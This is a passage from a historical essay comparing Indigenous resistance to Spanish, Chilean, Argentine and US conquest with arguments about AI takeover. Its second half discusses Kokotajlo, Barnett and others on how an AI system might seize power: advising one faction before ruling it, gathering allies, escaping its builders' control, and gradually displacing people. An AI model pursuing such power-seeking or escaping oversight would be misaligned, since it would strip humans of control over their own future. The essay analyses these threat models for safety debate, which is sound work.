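The victory gained the Lakotas a few months. Congress paid for more cavalry and stopped food supplies to the agencies until the Lakotas gave up the Black Hills. The treaty of 1868 required the signatures of three-quarters of Lakota men for any sale, but officials got only about a tenth to sign. Soldiers took guns and horses even from people who had stayed on the reservation. Other columns, guided by Crow, Arikara and other Indigenous scouts, followed the free camps through the winter and destroyed their food and shelter wherever they caught up. Crazy Horse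 surrendered in May 1877 with almost 900 people.

Sitting Bull, another leader, took his followers into Canada. British officials let them stay but did not feed or arm them. Hunger drove him back in 1881, when the herds there were failing. The northern bison disappeared from the United States over the next two years or so, after most Lakotas had surrendered. The loss of the herds kept them from returning to their old life, but the army had already defeated them.

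### What had changed

The largest change was that the invading armies drew on much larger populations. Spain had kept 1,500 soldiers on the Biobío with money from Peru. Chile's census counted 2.1 million people in 1875, about twenty for every Mapuche. The United States had 38.6 million in 1870, and Argentina grew from about 1.8 million in 1869 to 4 million in 1895. These states could quickly replace a lost regiment, which no Spanish governor of Chile could do.

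Local population mattered less than total population. In 1870 Dakota Territory had about as many settlers as there were Lakotas. The soldiers who fought the Lakotas came from further east, by rail and steamboat, and most of Dakota's settlers arrived after the war. In Texas, however, the settlers came first and had been taking Comanche territory for decades.

Transport let the armies of the 1870s make use of their numbers. They could keep several columns supplied at once, sometimes through a winter, when Plains peoples had to stay in a few sheltered valleys to feed their horses and be near their stored food. French armies had gone home after burning Haudenosaunee maize, but after Mackenzie's soldiers burned food, other columns were still in the field when the hunger began.

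Better weapons helped Chile more than the United States. They would have mattered less without supplies, as the Little Bighorn shows, and even a fort well stocked with repeating rifles needed regular deliveries of food.

The demand for land also let conquerors profit from territory with no people on it. Spaniards who lived from tribute had needed people to pay it, but Chile could sell empty land to wheat farmers. Argentina could sell land before its army had taken it, and railway companies in the United States could borrow against land they expected to sell. Mapuche and Lakota families who moved away to avoid an army now left behind the land the invader wanted.

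No rival power needed them as allies or would pay them to resist, either. Britain had stopped arming Indigenous nations against the United States after 1815. Mexico gave up its northern territories in 1848, which left the Comanches with the United States on most sides, though traders from New Mexico sold them supplies until the early 1870s.

### Had depopulation already decided it?

One could accept all of this and still think the outcome was unavoidable because earlier deaths had reduced these nations to a fraction of their old size, leaving them able to delay the settlers but never to hold so much land against them.

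A rough calculation shows how much sooner the losses could have left a people heavily outnumbered. If a people loses 80 per cent of its members and then stays the same size, the ratio of settlers to its members becomes five times as large. The settlers therefore reach any given ratio earlier, by the number of years their own population takes to grow fivefold. Chile's population grew by about 1.8 per cent a year between 1835 and 1875, and fivefold growth at that rate would take 90 years. Without the Mapuche loss, Chile would not have outnumbered the Mapuche by twenty to one until about the 1960s. The population of the United States grew by 3 per cent a year from 1790 to 1860, so the same loss would have brought a given ratio forward by 54 years.

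Those are long delays, though Chile hardly needed an advantage of twenty to one. If 570,000 Mapuche had still lived in the south in 1875, Chile would have outnumbered them by more than three to one, and they would still have had few modern guns. The calculation also assumes that the settler population would have grown just as fast if the land had been full, which is unlikely. English families spread into New England partly because epidemics had emptied its fields, and a United States confined to a crowded coast might never have reached the Plains with 38 million people. This version of the argument is the most persuasive because it depends on deaths across the whole continent and applies even to a growing people like the Lakotas.

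Gold in the Black Hills, a new market for bison leather and Chile's victory over Peru all affected the timing and course of the last wars, so it is too strong to call the loss of independence unavoidable. The Comanches had also regained territory in the 1860s with a fraction of their former numbers.

Conquests elsewhere also show that industrial states could take over a country without an earlier population collapse. Britain ruled most of India by the 1850s, and European governments divided up nearly all of Africa between about 1880 and 1914, though neither India nor Africa had first suffered a population loss comparable to that of the Americas.

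Depopulation better explains why the American conquests lasted. Most of India and Africa regained independence within a century or so because the colonised remained a large majority and their rulers could not keep holding them by force. A majority made foreign rule much harder to keep, but it was not always enough to end exclusion from power. In Bolivia and Guatemala, large Indigenous populations had little share in government for generations. The Mapuche, by contrast, were about 3 per cent of Chile's people in 1907.

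## What do these cases mean for arguments about AI takeover?

Some writers on artificial intelligence ask whether one AI system, or the people who control it, could start small and end up ruling everyone. They treat the Spanish conquests as a warning, because Cortés seems to have done something similar. They much less often discuss the Mapuche, the Haudenosaunee and the other peoples who held out, although these peoples faced the same diseases and sometimes the same invaders.

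### From Bostrom to the conquistadors

The debate's main term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Whether a lead is that large depends on the competition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction. For instance, smallpox nearly wiped out the Mandans in 1837, but the fur company whose boat carried it did not govern the survivors.

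In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group through Bostrom's chapter on the idea. One participant, JoshuaFox, offered the Spanish in sixteenth-century America as an example. He said a few hundred men with superior technology had conquered a large empire, and he thought this was not a fluke because it had happened at least twice. Others answered that the Spaniards had held rulers hostage, carried diseases to which they were immune, and gained far more than a few hundred local allies.

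The group also discussed how big a lead would have to be. By one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. If takeover requires more power than everyone else has combined, a small project would have to grow extraordinarily fast to achieve it.

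### Small forces with modest leads

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disputed that requirement in his February 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. He had read little more than Wikipedia on the subject when he wrote it, and he says he is not a historian.

Kokotajlo's third conqueror is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who helped draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had carried it out by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and no epidemic or civil war helped him. His enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

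Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place and quarrels internally. He thinks it needs better technology and cunning than its opponents, but not much better. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico, so he thinks equipment explains only part of the result. He attributes the rest to experience, because the Spaniards had already invaded other islands and kingdoms, while the Aztecs and Incas had never met anyone like them.

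On this argument, an AI system could take over without what Kokotajlo calls god-like technology. It might start as an adviser to one human faction in a war and end up as the real ruler.

He made the point more generally that June in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He said that military takeover is a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you, and that each victory brings allies for the next battle. According to the figures in his essay, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of Cortés's army in the final assault on Tenochtitlan.

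The same process can work for defenders. After the Mapuche victory at Curalaba in 1598, many of Spain's Indigenous allies changed sides, and seven cities fell within six years. The invaders' lead in experience could also disappear quickly. Lautaro taught his people how to beat cavalry about three years after the invasion began.

### Barnett's objection and Kokotajlo's replies

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, thought the essay had missed the main cause. Drawing on Jared Diamond and Alfred Crosby, he argued that Old World diseases had destroyed American societies, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He cited Africa as evidence. Europeans could not conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than the Incas'. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and the invaders fell ill instead.

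Barnett accepts that small groups with slight advantages have sometimes taken over large areas, but he denies that slight advantages are often sufficient by themselves. The claim he denies would matter most for an AI system with a slight lead.

Kokotajlo answered that disease had played no part in Afonso's success. In the Americas it had helped indirectly, by causing disorder and weakening the empires, but he thought it could not have reduced their strength by more than about 90 per cent. If his original lesson was that a small force could take a region 10,000 times its size, the corrected lesson would be that it could take one 1,000 times its size in a time of chaos. He considered that almost as worrying, because civil wars and other upheavals are common.

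He added the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his essay, but withdrew them after reading three long history books.

He recorded his predictions before reading the first of these, a nineteenth-century narrative of both conquests, and scored them himself in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He had been 80 per cent confident that he would conclude Cortés had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and he did. He thought the chance might even have been over 50 per cent. His reasons were that Cortés had controlled the emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and that the disease killed Tlaxcalans too.

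This does not refute Barnett's objection. If Cortés's chance without smallpox had been 15 per cent, disease would still have made most of the difference. Another commenter warned Kokotajlo that the book's outlook was badly dated and recommended that he read Matthew Restall.

The case of Afonso is also weaker than it looks. Barnett pointed out that Afonso mostly took trading ports, and Europeans held little more than ports in most of Asia for another two centuries. Kokotajlo replied that one of those ports, Malacca, was a city-state whose population and army were much larger than Afonso's force. Capturing it was a remarkable victory, but a much smaller achievement than ruling Mexico.

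Malaria kept European armies out of Africa, so nobody can tell how far their weapons and cunning would have taken them if they had stayed healthy. The African cases therefore do not settle the argument about AI takeover for either side.

### The 90 per cent dispute

Kokotajlo thinks a civilisation that loses 90 per cent of its people loses about 90 per cent of its power. Barnett thinks the loss of power is more like 99.9 per cent, because the survivors can no longer coordinate. Another commenter described their disagreement this way, and both men accepted the description.

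In a simple model, the power a society keeps after an epidemic is the share of its people who survive multiplied by the survivors' ability to act together, as a fraction of what it was before. If 90% of the people are lost, a tenth of the power remains on Kokotajlo's view, which in effect treats that ability as unchanged. Barnett's figure implies that the ability falls to a hundredth of its earlier level, which leaves a thousandth of the power. An empire that had been 10,000 times as strong as its invaders would still be 1,000 times as strong on Kokotajlo's view, but only ten times as strong on Barnett's, an advantage that horses and steel might overcome.

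Barnett expected an epidemic to make coordination collapse. A foreign army tends to unite people, but people who do not know how a disease spreads may blame one another for it, and many of the survivors are weak or busy nursing the sick. Kokotajlo replied that the early loss in Mexico was nearer 50 per cent, comparable with the Black Death, and he doubted that small bands of adventurers had taken over European kingdoms after the plague.

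The commenter asked whether a historical survey of civilisations that had lost 90 per cent of their people would resolve the disagreement. Kokotajlo tentatively said yes, but he expected such cases to be rare and power to be hard to measure. He also said that most states would fall to their neighbours anyway after losing 90 per cent of their strength.

The peoples of the Americas provide at least a small survey.

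| People | Estimated loss | Period of the loss | What they did during or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandans | Over 90% | A few months in 1837 | Joined the Hidatsas in a shared village |
| Maya of Lake Petén Itzá | 88% | 1697–1707 | Rebelled in 1704 and nearly retook the island capital |
| Jemez | About 87% | 1620s to 1681 | Took part in the Pueblo revolt of 1680 |
| Mapuche | 74–85% | From 1550; low point undated | Destroyed seven Spanish cities, 1598–1604 |
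| Mohawks | 63% | First epidemic, from 1634 | Helped break up four neighbouring nations by 1660 |

The Mandans come closest to the case Barnett and Kokotajlo were imagining, and they did lose nearly all their power. But their fighting men fell from roughly 320 to 30, which would have left them helpless on either view.

The Mapuche are a better test because so many of them remained. Even after losing 80 per cent of their population, they would have had about fifteen fighting men for every soldier in Spain's frontier army. Within weeks of Curalaba they organised a general rising among dozens of levos that had no common ruler. They could hardly have done that if their ability to act together had fallen to a hundredth of its old level. By then they were forming larger alliances than they had in 1550, so c had probably risen.

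In the short run, Barnett's view fits Chile better. Lautaro had about 8,000 men in 1554 and about 1,200 in 1557, after an epidemic and a famine. His army shrank by 85 per cent, probably more than the share of the population that had died, though disease was not the only cause.

The Haudenosaunee case is the clearest support for Barnett's argument. The epidemic at Onondaga during the American Revolution killed few people, but it put out the league's council fire just as the nations had to choose sides.

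A nation's power therefore depended on whether the deaths broke the institutions through which its people acted together, and on how soon the next attack came, rather than on population alone. After 1634 the Mohawks had years to reorganise before any colonial army marched against them, while the Aztecs had months. Barnett could therefore be right about Tenochtitlan but wrong about how losing most of its people affects a nation in general.

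### When the chance to expel the invaders closes

Long resistance seems to count directly against Kokotajlo's argument. One commenter made a similar objection to him, writing that Cortés and Pizarro had destroyed two unpopular empires with local help, but that most people in the Americas came under real control only much later.

Kokotajlo's best answer to the history of slow conquest is in the discussion under *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He wrote that the important question is how long the invaded people have a realistic chance of driving the invaders out. Once they lose that chance, they have been conquered in the sense that matters, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive. With AI, people would lose their chance when unsafe systems had too much political, social and military power for anyone to remove them. He could imagine people having decades to act,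 or only a year.

The Chilean case partly supports him. After Lautaro died in 1557, the colony was never in as much danger again, and it grew into the republic that occupied the Araucanía in 1883. In hindsight, one could reasonably say that the Mapuche lost their best chance when Lautaro died.

The Mapuche drove the Spaniards out of Mapuche country about forty years after Lautaro's death and then kept most of that land for almost three centuries. The chance to stop the Spaniards therefore did not end on the same date in Santiago and the Araucanía. The Spanish hold on Santiago may be the better comparison for AI, since a system that was secure in one place could keep growing there. But a people that keeps its own government for another dozen generations has still gained a great deal, and Kokotajlo's test leaves that out.

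The Pueblos are a harder case for him. By 1650 Spain had ruled them for half a century, and a well-informed observer would probably have said that the chance to expel the Spaniards had passed. Thirty years later the Pueblos drove them out. Most of the towns lost their independence again in the 1690s, though the Hopis kept theirs.

Kokotajlo could answer that the Pueblos' chance had been there all along, since they succeeded. But if people can tell when the chance ended only from the outcome, they can't use the test while it would still help. A usable version needs signs that people can check beforehand. In New Mexico, those signs would have included the number of armed colonists (about 170), their distance from the nearest help, and the fact that runners could still carry knotted cords from town to town.

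Five years later, Barnett returned to the question of timing with Erdil and Besiroglu in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They reject the idea of a sharp line between AI systems too weak to resist correction and systems too strong to correct. They expect a long middle period, when AI systems would be in a position like Microsoft's, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. People could find and fix problems during that period. All three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they are not neutral.

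Spanish Chile was in a middle period of this kind for more than two centuries, during which neither side could remove the other. The Mapuche used the time to acquire horses and iron and to build alliances. The colony grew, and by 1875 Chile had about twenty people for every Mapuche. Gradual change gives defenders time to learn, but it does not favour them if the other side is growing faster.

### What the cases refute

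The Mapuche case refutes the claim that a huge lead in one domain always brings quick dominance. Europeans were far more resistant to disease, yet the Araucanía stayed independent until 1883.

Kokotajlo instead claims that quick conquest by a small force is occasionally possible. No number of failures can refute that, but failures do affect how likely such a conquest is. In his essay, he denies choosing his cases to fit his claim, noting that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered about, found little and starved.

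Spanish expeditions also failed among large populations, as Valdivia's and Loyola's did in Chile. Neither man was attacking an empire, which may be why such defeats seldom appear in the AI debate. If they should be counted, the Spanish success rate is much lower, and the successes in Mexico and Peru depended a good deal on the subjects and tax systems of the Aztec and Inca empires.

Another commenter gave Kokotajlo an example from India that fits this pattern but involved no great epidemic. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company won the battle of Plassey after Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of Bengal's ruler, agreed to change sides. The company later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

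These cases don't refute the argument that several advantages together can bring quick dominance, even if none would alone. The defeats of the Mapuche, Comanches and Lakotas in the 1870s and 1880s fit that argument well.

Mapuche resistance also gives little reason to think that a modern state could resist an AI takeover. A modern state has tax records, a chain of command and a population that depends on fixed supplies of food and power, which makes it more like the Aztec Empire than Mapuche society. Whoever captured its government could rule through it. But no single government rules the world, so capturing one would leave the others in place.

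Allies would matter in either case. *Cortés, AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors*, a 2024 post, suggests that a marginal lead combined with alliances could be enough for an AI system to take over. It also suggests that the system might keep its promises to its allies, since the Spaniards gave theirs substantial long-term benefits. The Tlaxcalans did get some tribute exemptions and the right to bear arms. In Chile, however, Spanish soldiers kidnapped children from friendly communities and sold them, so joining the stronger side early did not guarantee good treatment.

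### Where the comparison breaks down

Colonists did not direct the epidemics that helped them, and the same diseases killed their Indigenous allies and workers. An actor with a lead in cyberattacks or persuasion could choose whom to target and when. In this respect, the American cases probably understate what a large lead in one domain could do.

These cases may also understate the effect of numbers. Spain's army in Chile was small, and some of its soldiers deserted to the Mapuche. The owner of an AI system can copy it as often as the available computers and electricity allow, and every copy begins with the same skills. Pizarro had to seek out and question Cortés to learn from the conquest of Mexico. But identical copies would also share their weaknesses. Once the Mapuche knew that Spanish horses tired in the heat, they could use that against every cavalry force they met.

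An AI system that reasons well might lead in several domains at once, whereas immunity to smallpox did not make anyone better at strategy or diplomacy. Kokotajlo mentions drone piloting, cyberwarfare, propaganda and the analysis of military intelligence. Of the differences between AI and these cases, this one most supports the fear of a takeover, because quick conquests came from advantages in several domains combined.

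Rivals greatly helped the defenders. Mohawks could buy guns with beaver skins because Dutch traders wanted the skins. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a lay reader's comparison written with AI in mind, makes the same point about the Māori of New Zealand. The Māori rapidly adopted firearms through trade, built strong fortifications and had leaders with whom the British could negotiate. They lost most of their land, but kept more land and legal recognition than Aboriginal Australians did.

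The equivalent today would be other AI systems close behind the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced system might give a decisive advantage over competitors with today's AI but not over those only slightly behind, and that a large lead may be hard to establish. The newsletter article *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also says such an advantage is less likely if systems improve over months or years, because several projects would advance together. In contrast, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects the leader, beyond a certain point, to keep or widen its lead indefinitely.

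Some European leads in the Americas did not last. By the early seventeenth century, Mapuche raiders could field more horses than the Spanish colony could. The newsletter article proposes calling an advantage decisive only if its holder could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Spain never had a decisive advantage over the Mapuche by that standard. Depending on a rival supplier was also risky, as the Haudenosaunee found after Britain removed the French from Canada. Human defenders relying on a second AI system would likewise need to be sure that it stayed on their side, and Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well with one another even while they compete.

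Nuclear-armed states can threaten to destroy a distant attacker's capital, a defence that no Indigenous nation had. Comanche raiders could empty a Mexican district, but they could not threaten the survival of a distant imperial capital. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines a race between states to build superintelligent AI, argues that the winner would have a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. That condition is demanding, but it applies most clearly to one state attacking another. An AI system that gained power inside many countries at once would offer no obvious target for a missile.

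Much of the 2025 writing is about a government using AI to dominate other governments, whereas Kokotajlo was mainly concerned with AI systems that take power for themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) connects the two by warning that advanced systems will probably have goals of their own, so a state that built one to gain a decisive advantage might not be the one to benefit. It also leaves open what form such an advantage would take and how much intelligence it would require. The Spanish Crown had a similar problem with Cortés, who invaded Mexico against orders and defeated the force sent to arrest him. The Crown eventually took control of what he had won, partly because he still wanted its recognition, but an AI system might not want anything comparable from the state that built it.

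Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also compared humanity with the Aztecs in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) calls the comparison striking but inadequate, because the paper expects systems pursuing other goals to displace people gradually rather than in a war. The nineteenth-century frontier fits that worry better than the siege of Tenochtitlan does. Spaniards who lived on tribute needed the people who paid it, which gave those people some bargaining power, but later settlers could do without Indigenous people. Whether AI systems keep needing human workers may therefore matter more than how suddenly they rise.
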